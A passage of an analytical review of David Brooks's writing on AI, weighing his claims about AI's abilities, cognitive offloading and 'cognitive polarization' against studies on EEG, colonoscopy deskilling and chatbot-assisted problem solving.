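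Ahlqvist also complains that the only danger Brooks mentions is misuse by bad people. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, three of the most cited AI researchers, have voiced concern that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Brooks does not respond to them or to Hofstadter, whose argument he had found hard to dismiss a year earlier.

### Testing the forecast in 2026

The fourth step of Brooks's argument mixes claims about what AI can do with claims about what, if anything, it is like to be an AI. Causal reasoning and narrative are abilities, consciousness and emotion are matters of inner experience, and "understanding" could refer to either.

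The columns' claims about AI's abilities have held up badly. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson reported in his blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that on 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in theoretical computer science open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent, a quantity computed from a square table of numbers, grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Both proofs have versions that a computer program can check line by line.

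This is hard to reconcile with the view that AI rearranges what people have already thought, since no human had found a proof in over forty years. Even if the proofs combine known techniques, so do most proofs by human mathematicians.

Protein design is a better test of reasoning about cause and effect than mathematics, because the designer has to choose a molecule that will do something in the physical world. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that proteins based on its general-purpose model's designs showed evidence of binding across five targets in laboratory tests. Specialized biology models helped, so the result is only partial evidence against Fletcher's claim, but it is much more than Brooks's account of AI in 2024 would lead one to expect.

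One forecast in the column has held up well. Brooks quoted the investor Peter Thiel, who expected AI to be worse for "math people" than for "word people" because it was improving faster at mathematics. Brooks offered this as good news for liberal arts graduates. But it fits awkwardly with the rest of the column, which presents AI as a modest helper for marketing pamphlets and fund-raising requests, because a machine that outdoes experts at some of the hardest reasoning people attempt can do much more than that.

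None of this shows whether AI is conscious or feels anything. Whether a proof is valid or a protein binds doesn't depend on what its creator experienced while making it. Inferring consciousness from the proof requires another premise, such as Hofstadter's view that wherever there is thinking there is some consciousness. Someone who accepts that premise should take the 2026 results as evidence of machine consciousness. Brooks rejects it, so he can consistently continue to say that the system that found the proof felt nothing, but that wouldn't show that AI will remain a minor tool.

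### Excellence without effort

In July 2025 Brooks shifted his focus from AI's limits to the mental work its users stop doing. In a column that The Spokesman-Review reprinted as *Junk food for the mind*, he accuses AI of a "malevolent seduction: excellence without effort". He argues that people who rely on it come to believe they are thinking well when they have skipped the labor that good thinking takes. A year earlier he had welcomed the prospect of AI improving the work of weaker performers, such as an immigrant writing in a new language. The two columns are compatible, since a tool can improve an essay without improving the writer, but in 2024 he showed little concern about whether the writer improved.

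His main evidence is an experiment from the MIT Media Lab. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) had 54 participants write essays over four months, in three groups of 18. One group used a large language model, one used a search engine and one used no tools. Everyone wrote under the same condition for three sessions. In a fourth session, which only 18 people completed, those who had used the AI wrote without it, and those who had written unaided used it.

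The researchers recorded electrical activity at the scalp with electroencephalography (EEG) while participants wrote. They estimated connectivity, roughly how well the signal at one electrode predicts the signal at another, and in which direction. Unaided writers had the strongest and most widespread connectivity, search users came next, and AI users had the weakest. Brooks reports that total connectivity was 34 to 48 percent lower in the search group than among unaided writers, and up to 55 percent lower in the AI group.

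AI users' essays contained many more names, places and dates but resembled one another more closely. AI users also felt the least ownership of their essays, and about 83 percent had difficulty quoting from what they had just written. When they wrote unaided in the fourth session, they showed reduced connectivity in the alpha and beta bands, two ranges of brain rhythm. Kosmyna and colleagues interpreted this as under-engagement and used the term "cognitive debt" for the long-term harm.

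Brooks told readers that the study's sample was very small, that the paper had not yet been peer reviewed and that they should "put in all your caveats". He also noted that the researchers had been careful in public. He still said the study suggests something "intuitively true" and called its brain data "scary". Citing the saying that neurons that fire together wire together, he argued that people who let a bot think for them are diminishing their intellectual potential.

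The study can't support that last claim. In Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, Kosmyna said the study did not show "dumbness in the brain" and could not establish whether habitual chatbot use reshapes thinking long term. In *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) asked journalists to avoid words such as "harm", "brain rot" and "terrifying findings".

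Brooks's reading goes further than the data, but the paper encouraged it, and the researchers were not always restrained themselves. They wrote in the abstract that AI users "consistently underperformed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels". Kosmyna told Time that she had released the paper before peer review because she feared a policymaker would soon propose a "GPT kindergarten".

### What the critics found

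The largest problem is that most of the brain recordings compare people doing different amounts of work, so lower activity among AI users doesn't show that AI weakened their brains. By the last sessions, according to Time, AI users were often copying and pasting, which would explain why they showed less activity associated with writing and couldn't quote sentences they had not written. Only the fourth session could reveal an effect that lasted after people stopped using AI, and it had 18 people across both groups.

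In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculated that the preprint's design needed about 159 participants for a 95 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Even the more usual 80 percent chance would require roughly 100, nearly twice as many as the study had. The study's researchers also ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes without clearly explaining how they chose them or corrected for the number. With that many tests, dozens will look significant by chance alone.

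Some of the criticisms affect the main findings. The preprint counts a connection as significant if it is stronger in one group than in another, so having fewer such connections does not necessarily mean less brain activity. In the beta band, the AI group had more of them than the unaided writers. The preprint also contradicts itself about the fourth session. Its results section reports higher quoting accuracy for the people who had lost AI, while its discussion reports it for the people who had just gained it.

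Brooks summed up the results as "more effort, more reward" and wrote that search users quoted their essays better than AI users, and that unaided writers were "a lot better". But Stanković and colleagues also point out that the study found no significant difference in quoting between search users and unaided writers. Search users had outside help and showed no significant loss on this measure, so the problem may be having the text written for you rather than using a tool.

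Evangelista (2026) argues in *Débito cognitivo ou déficit metodológico?* that the study has faults in both its technique and its idea of what cognition is. *PAUSE* was still citing the study as a preprint in September 2026.

### Better evidence, and a harder remedy

Brooks's narrower claim, that students learn less when AI does their work, does not depend on the MIT study. *PAUSE* summarizes a 2026 analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on problems that AI can easily answer, and later did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered. No one assigned students to use or avoid AI, so the analysis can't prove that AI caused these changes. But it measured learning over a long period in a very large sample, and I would trust it much more than the EEG results.

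The rest of the column's evidence is weaker. Brooks says OpenAI's figure that one in three students uses its products is far too low, because almost every hand went up when he asked a roomful of students. He also reports that assigned homework fell from about 25 hours a week in 1960 to about 15 by 2015. He uses this decline, which came before chatbots, to suggest that students had already pushed coursework aside for other activities and would naturally hand it to a machine.

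He therefore thinks the crucial question is motivation. People who want to be strong have to go to the gym, and people who want good judgment have to read and write on their own. Some people use AI to think more, and he would like more stigma and shame attached to using it to think less.

*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a study of students' habits with generative AI, found that neither academic seniority nor experience with the tools automatically made students more responsible users. It raises the possibility of a cycle in which students hand over the work, lose some of the ability to do it and then need the tool more. If that is right, shame may not be enough, because some students who want to write the essay themselves will no longer be able to.

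## Atlantic essays on AI, 2026

In his 2025 column on students and AI, Brooks contrasted people who use AI to think more with people who use it to think less. He built a long Atlantic essay around that contrast in June 2026, about five months after joining the magazine. Political Wire's *The People Who Will Thrive in the AI Age* (2026), which has the same title as the essay, quotes the essay's guiding principle: "When intelligence is plentiful, volition is valuable."

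The idea came partly from a book he was planning on motivation. In *David Brooks on Audacity, AI, and the American Psyche (Live at 92NY)* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025), he told Tyler Cowen that people greatly overvalue intelligence and know little about "conation", psychologists' word for where desires come from. He also mentioned an AI chief executive he couldn't name who judges job candidates by asking whether they are "a force of nature".

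The essay opens with evidence that AI has not given workers more leisure. Researchers at the software company ActivTrak analyzed the digital activity of more than 10,000 workers. After people adopted AI, the time they spent on email, messaging and chat more than doubled, and their use of business software rose by 94 percent. Brooks compares this with cars and planes, which make each trip faster and so lead people to take more trips. If people fill the time they save with more work, it matters a great deal what they want to do with that time.

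### Passengers, optimizers and marathoners

Brooks expects people to differ mainly in their need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys and seeks out hard thinking. It correlates with intelligence, but plenty of clever people dislike mental effort. He divides the scale into three groups.

"Productive passengers" have a low need for cognition. AI makes them more productive by making their tasks easy, and Brooks thinks this ease will also weaken their minds. "Mental marathoners" have a high need for cognition and will keep thinking for themselves even when a machine could do it, much as people run 26.2 miles despite owning cars. One drawback, he adds, citing research on this trait, is that such people can be very hard to persuade once they have reached a conclusion.

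The "reluctant optimizers" in the middle know the danger and mean to resist it, but Brooks thinks their resolve will fail in a busy week. He explains this by contrasting two attitudes to effort. Schools traditionally have a cultivation mentality, in which students become better thinkers by struggling with hard tasks. Technology companies have an optimization mentality and look for a machine that removes the struggle. Brooks quotes a former head of search at Google who wanted to reduce "every possible friction point" between users and the information they were looking for.

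Brooks's best illustration comes from Chris Sibben, the head of a small private school in Virginia. Sibben showed students a film that more than 200 artists had spent over five years making, and one student objected that AI could have made it in five minutes. Sibben took this as a moral judgment that only the product matters, not the person who becomes capable of making it. The example reflects the same concern with moral formation as Brooks's books on character.

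Brooks forecasts "cognitive polarization", a society split between people who use AI to think more and people who use it to think less. He expects the first group to become ever more productive and happy and the rest to form "a kind of mental underclass", until the two groups look almost like different species. He cites several studies in support.

### What happened to the endoscopists

In the essay, Brooks writes that doctors found precancerous lesions in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before they started using AI, and in 22.4 percent after they had used it and "then had it taken away". He concludes that their skills had seriously declined.

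The figures are right, but the 22.4 percent describes doctors who were still using AI on other days, not doctors who had lost access to it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI polyp detector in late 2021. The centres were part of a trial that switched the detector on for some days and off for others. The study compares 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the detector was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all performed without AI.

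The drop was statistically significant, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But this was an observational study of 19 doctors, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Total colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may search less carefully when they are busier, and patients from a waiting list may have fewer lesions to find.

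Two other results make the study harder to interpret. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous precancerous growths) per colonoscopy hardly changed. And with the AI on, doctors found lesions in 25.3 percent of colonoscopies, below the 28.4 percent from before any of them used it. They may have lost so much skill that the AI could not make up for it, but a change in patients or workload would also explain the lower rate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, identified no other direct evidence of deskilling and treats the result as an early signal.

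A Norwegian trial from the same month as Brooks's essay comes closer to the situation he describes. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost it. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3 percent of colonoscopies before AI and 27.2 percent after losing it. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 percent to 39.5 percent with AI, then fell to 36.3 percent without it. Neither group's performance after losing AI differed significantly from before.

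Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once the AI is gone. Their trial can't rule out a modest loss, because some inexperienced doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last phase and may have been improving with practice anyway. Still, it is the better test of what happens when doctors lose AI, and it found no clear decline.

### Ten minutes with a chatbot

A set of randomized experiments gives Brooks stronger support. For *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people online. Half or slightly more worked through a series of problems with a chatbot in a sidebar, and the rest worked without one. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to do alone. Participants could skip any problem.

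| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved alone, AI group vs control | Skipped, AI group vs control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% vs 74% | 20% vs 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% vs 77% | 10% vs 7% (not significant) |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% vs 89% | 8% vs 1% |

The first result probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but people in the AI group could pass that test by copying the chatbot's answers, so more weak students stayed in that group. In the second experiment, they screened everyone with a test before the chatbot appeared, and the gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

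Still, as Brooks accurately reports, people did worse alone after using AI for 10 to 15 minutes. But Liu and colleagues tested them immediately afterward and say they don't know whether the effect would last for hours or days. Participants also received the same pay however many problems they solved or skipped, so a student facing an exam might persist longer.

Brooks also cites research from the Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania on "cognitive surrender", or accepting whatever an AI tells you. The researchers programmed an AI to give occasional wrong answers, and he reports that people accepted those answers 80 percent of the time. This is worrying if the answer matters and the user could have checked it, but relying on a source that is usually right can be sensible when checking takes time. The experiment also measured how far people trusted the AI, which doesn't establish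 whether using AI had weakened their judgment.

### Would society split in two?

For Brooks's forecast to come true, the losses would have to build up over years and fall mainly on people with a low or medium need for cognition. The studies give little support for either condition.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) followed people for longer and had mixed results. Participants judged the accuracy of information with and without AI over four weeks. Their unaided accuracy after using the AI got worse from week to week, which fits Brooks's fears. But their accuracy at the start of each new session did not fall in the same way, so they seem to have recovered between sessions. They also gained no lasting skill from the AI's help. The ten-year analysis of tutoring software is stronger, though not conclusive, evidence that learning losses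 can last.

The evidence on personality is even weaker. Brooks cites research on need for cognition and research on AI use, but no study that measured the trait first and then followed people as they used AI. The Polish doctors he uses to illustrate productive passengers are an odd example, because they had 27.6 years of experience on average. If AI did weaken their skills, their long experience did not protect them, and there is no reason to think they disliked hard thinking.

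The second fractions experiment gives the best hint of a split. About 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65 percent of the problems alone. Those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 percent, almost the same as people who never had the chatbot. But participants chose how to use it. Both kinds of user had done about equally well on the screening test, but that was only three easy problems, a poor measure of who enjoys a hard one. Asking for answers may have made people give up, or it may have appealed to those already inclined to. Brooks's own theory gives some reason to suspect the second explanation.

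His prediction that the marathoners will be "happier and happier" also fits badly with the opening of his essay. In a passage that Belshaw quotes in *Need for cognition*, Brooks reports that workers in the ActivTrak study spent 9 percent less time on focused, uninterrupted work, and describes their hours as more crowded and frazzled. The people most eager to take on more with AI could easily end up the most harried.

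Belshaw, who writes about technology on his own website, calls the worry about a mental underclass overblown, without arguing the point in any detail. He finds the three types "a little twee" but sees merit in Brooks's point about need for cognition. More usefully, he remarks that Brooks never mentions neurodiversity. Someone with dyslexia may love difficult ideas and find writing them down exhausting. Under Brooks's advice, that person's use of AI to draft a memo would count as a failure of effort, when it may free them to think harder about the content.

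Overall, the studies support a warning against handing over work that you still need to practise. They are much too short, and provide too little evidence about who is affected, to support a forecast of two cognitive classes. Brooks partly retreats from the forecast, saying that this future is not inevitable because willpower responds strongly to circumstances. If schools and workplaces can change how much people want to think, the groups are much less like separate species than he suggests.

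### Hints, librarians and the desire to learn

Brooks suggests that people ask AI for hints instead of answers, and write out their own analysis on a blank page before asking AI to challenge it. He also suggests doing one task without AI after every task done with it. He accepts using AI to write functional emails but not essays or memos, and he would shame people who use it for those.

Brooks's favourite method is to have Claude direct him to thinkers rather than think for him. If he wants to understand child development, he asks it to imagine a debate between the psychologists Jean Piaget and Erik Erikson, and then to recommend books by them. He says it works much better as "a brilliant librarian" than as an oracle. The book recommendations are important because a chatbot can attribute to Piaget an opinion he never held, and a reader can discover the error by reading Piaget.

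Brooks was already using this method in July 2025, when he was much less impressed by AI. He told Cowen that it was "basically useless" for his research because on questions such as love it repeated the pabulum of random websites. He had never asked it to write a column in his style, and admitted that one reason was that he was "too afraid to do it because I might be impressed". He also called AI "kryptonite" for college students who let it write their papers. When Cowen asked whether this was worse than old-fashioned cheating, Brooks said the older kind at least took some creativity.

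The fractions experiment gives some support to the advice to ask for hints, though people chose how to use the chatbot. Brooks is more confident than he should be about redesigned bots. Citing the writer Alberto Romero, he says that AI tutors improve learning and motivation. But Liu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which high school students practised mathematics with GPT-4 and then did worse without it. A version designed as a tutor only partly reduced the harm. They think such fixes may help slightly but will be "band-aids" as long as an AI that gives complete answers is always available.

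The distinction between rote and creative work also has a problem. Adding fractions looks like rote work, and any calculator can do it, but students who never master it will struggle with algebra. A beginner may need to do a task that an experienced adult can safely hand over.

Brooks proposes that schools shift their focus from content and intelligence to volition. He relies on the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory, which holds that people feel motivated when they control their choices, feel their skills growing and believe that the people around them care about them. From his own experience, he adds admiration for great people and works of art, and apprenticeship to someone who loves the work, as sources of motivation. He wants schools to ask students what they most want and what is worth wanting, but he leaves each school to work out how.

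Brooks gives a good account of why students might want to write their own essays, but it fits poorly with his call for shame. He argues that grades weaken students' interest because outside rewards crowd out the desire to learn. Shame is also an outside pressure, so it might stop a student from using a chatbot without making the student more curious.

In The Common Reader's *Will Imagination be the Key to Thriving in the Age of AI?*, the literary critic Henry Oliver argues that Brooks overlooks the role of imagination in motivation. People have to picture a life, he says, before they can set out to live it. He recommends novelists such as Jane Austen, George Eliot and Henry James, and suspects that imagination will determine who ends up on which side of any cognitive divide. His evidence is mostly a list of scientists and economists influenced by literature, which can't show that reading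 novels makes people more driven. But his point improves Brooks's proposal, because teenagers who have seen only a few kinds of life will give limited answers when a school asks what they want most.

The evangelical writer Russell Moore interviewed Brooks about the essay in July 2026. The episode notes for The Russell Moore Show summarize Brooks's case as one for enthusiasm and volition over optimizing every task. Moore gives a different reason for making the effort. In a Christianity Today article excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *AI, Your Brain, and Faith*, he argues that a person's abilities exist partly for other people's benefit. Someone who lets AI prepare a Bible class, for example, may lose a gift that the rest of the church needs. Brooks writes mostly about what effort does for the person making it, so Moore's argument can appeal to people who don't want to become mental marathoners.

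### Machines that cannot hunger

Brooks ends the essay by arguing that reason can't be what defines humanity. People used to think that it set them apart from animals, but he now expects that "soon there will be entities that are much smarter than us". In 2024 he had predicted that AI would "simply be a useful tool".

Brooks argues that AI can't "hunger for things". It has no biological needs to push it to grow and explore. More importantly, in his view, it has no self, meaning no person it used to be, no person it hopes to become and no "order of loves". That phrase recalls the account of sin as disordered love in *The Road to Character*. He allows that reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a system for good results, gives AI a thin layer of something like motivation, but he thinks the models are overwhelmingly about predicting. He concludes that humans are defined by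 the drives that make them take on hard things and the aspirations that direct those drives.

Reason may not separate people from machines, but biological needs such as hunger aren't enough to distinguish people either, because animals share them. Aspiration is a better candidate, since a dog presumably doesn't think about what it would like to become.

The larger difficulty is that "desire" can mean either a felt longing or behavior that steers toward a goal. An AI agent fixing a program can write code, run it, read the error message and try something else until the program works. It may feel nothing, but it keeps going after failure, which is much of what employers pay for when they hire a determined person. The thinness of the reinforcement learning layer doesn't settle the matter either, because a short stage of training can greatly change how a system uses what it learned before.

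Brooks's argument is therefore stronger as a claim about what makes a human life worth living than as a guide to who will thrive at work. A machine that finishes a task without caring about it is no substitute for a person who cares. But if agents can supply persistence as well as intelligence, persistence will become plentiful too. People will still have to decide which goals are worth pursuing, but that takes judgment as much as drive, and a few people could set goals for many machines.

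The same distinction matters for safety. Brooks told Cowen that he was "unthreatened" by AI, for much the same reasons as in his 2024 column, and added that AI has no motivation. This was the closest he came in that conversation to a view on catastrophic risk. The June essay is about what AI does to its users and contains no proposals for safety policy. But a lack of felt motivation is little reassurance, because a system that pursues a badly chosen goal can do harm whether or not it wants anything, and a more capable system can do more harm.

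### Seeing people as less human

Brooks turned to relations between people in a second Atlantic essay, "AI Is Already Making Us Less Human", published by early September 2026. As the title suggests, he thinks the harm has already begun. Research by Hye-young Kim and Ann McGill offers one way this could happen. They found that when people see human traits in machines, especially emotional abilities, they can come to dehumanize other people, seeing them as if they lacked qualities such as feeling.

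This danger differs from the one in the June essay. Someone who does all their hard thinking unaided could still chat with a sympathetic bot every evening and become colder toward colleagues. Need for cognition offers no obvious protection. The finding concerns how people judge one another, though, and much longer studies would be needed to show that years of using chatbots make a whole society less humane.

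If Kim and McGill are right, Brooks's insistence that AI has no self may be useful as well as true, because people who remember it would be less likely to confuse AI with humans. It is hard to remember in practice. Brooks himself attributed a desire to chatbots when he told Cowen that he disliked them because "they want to please you".
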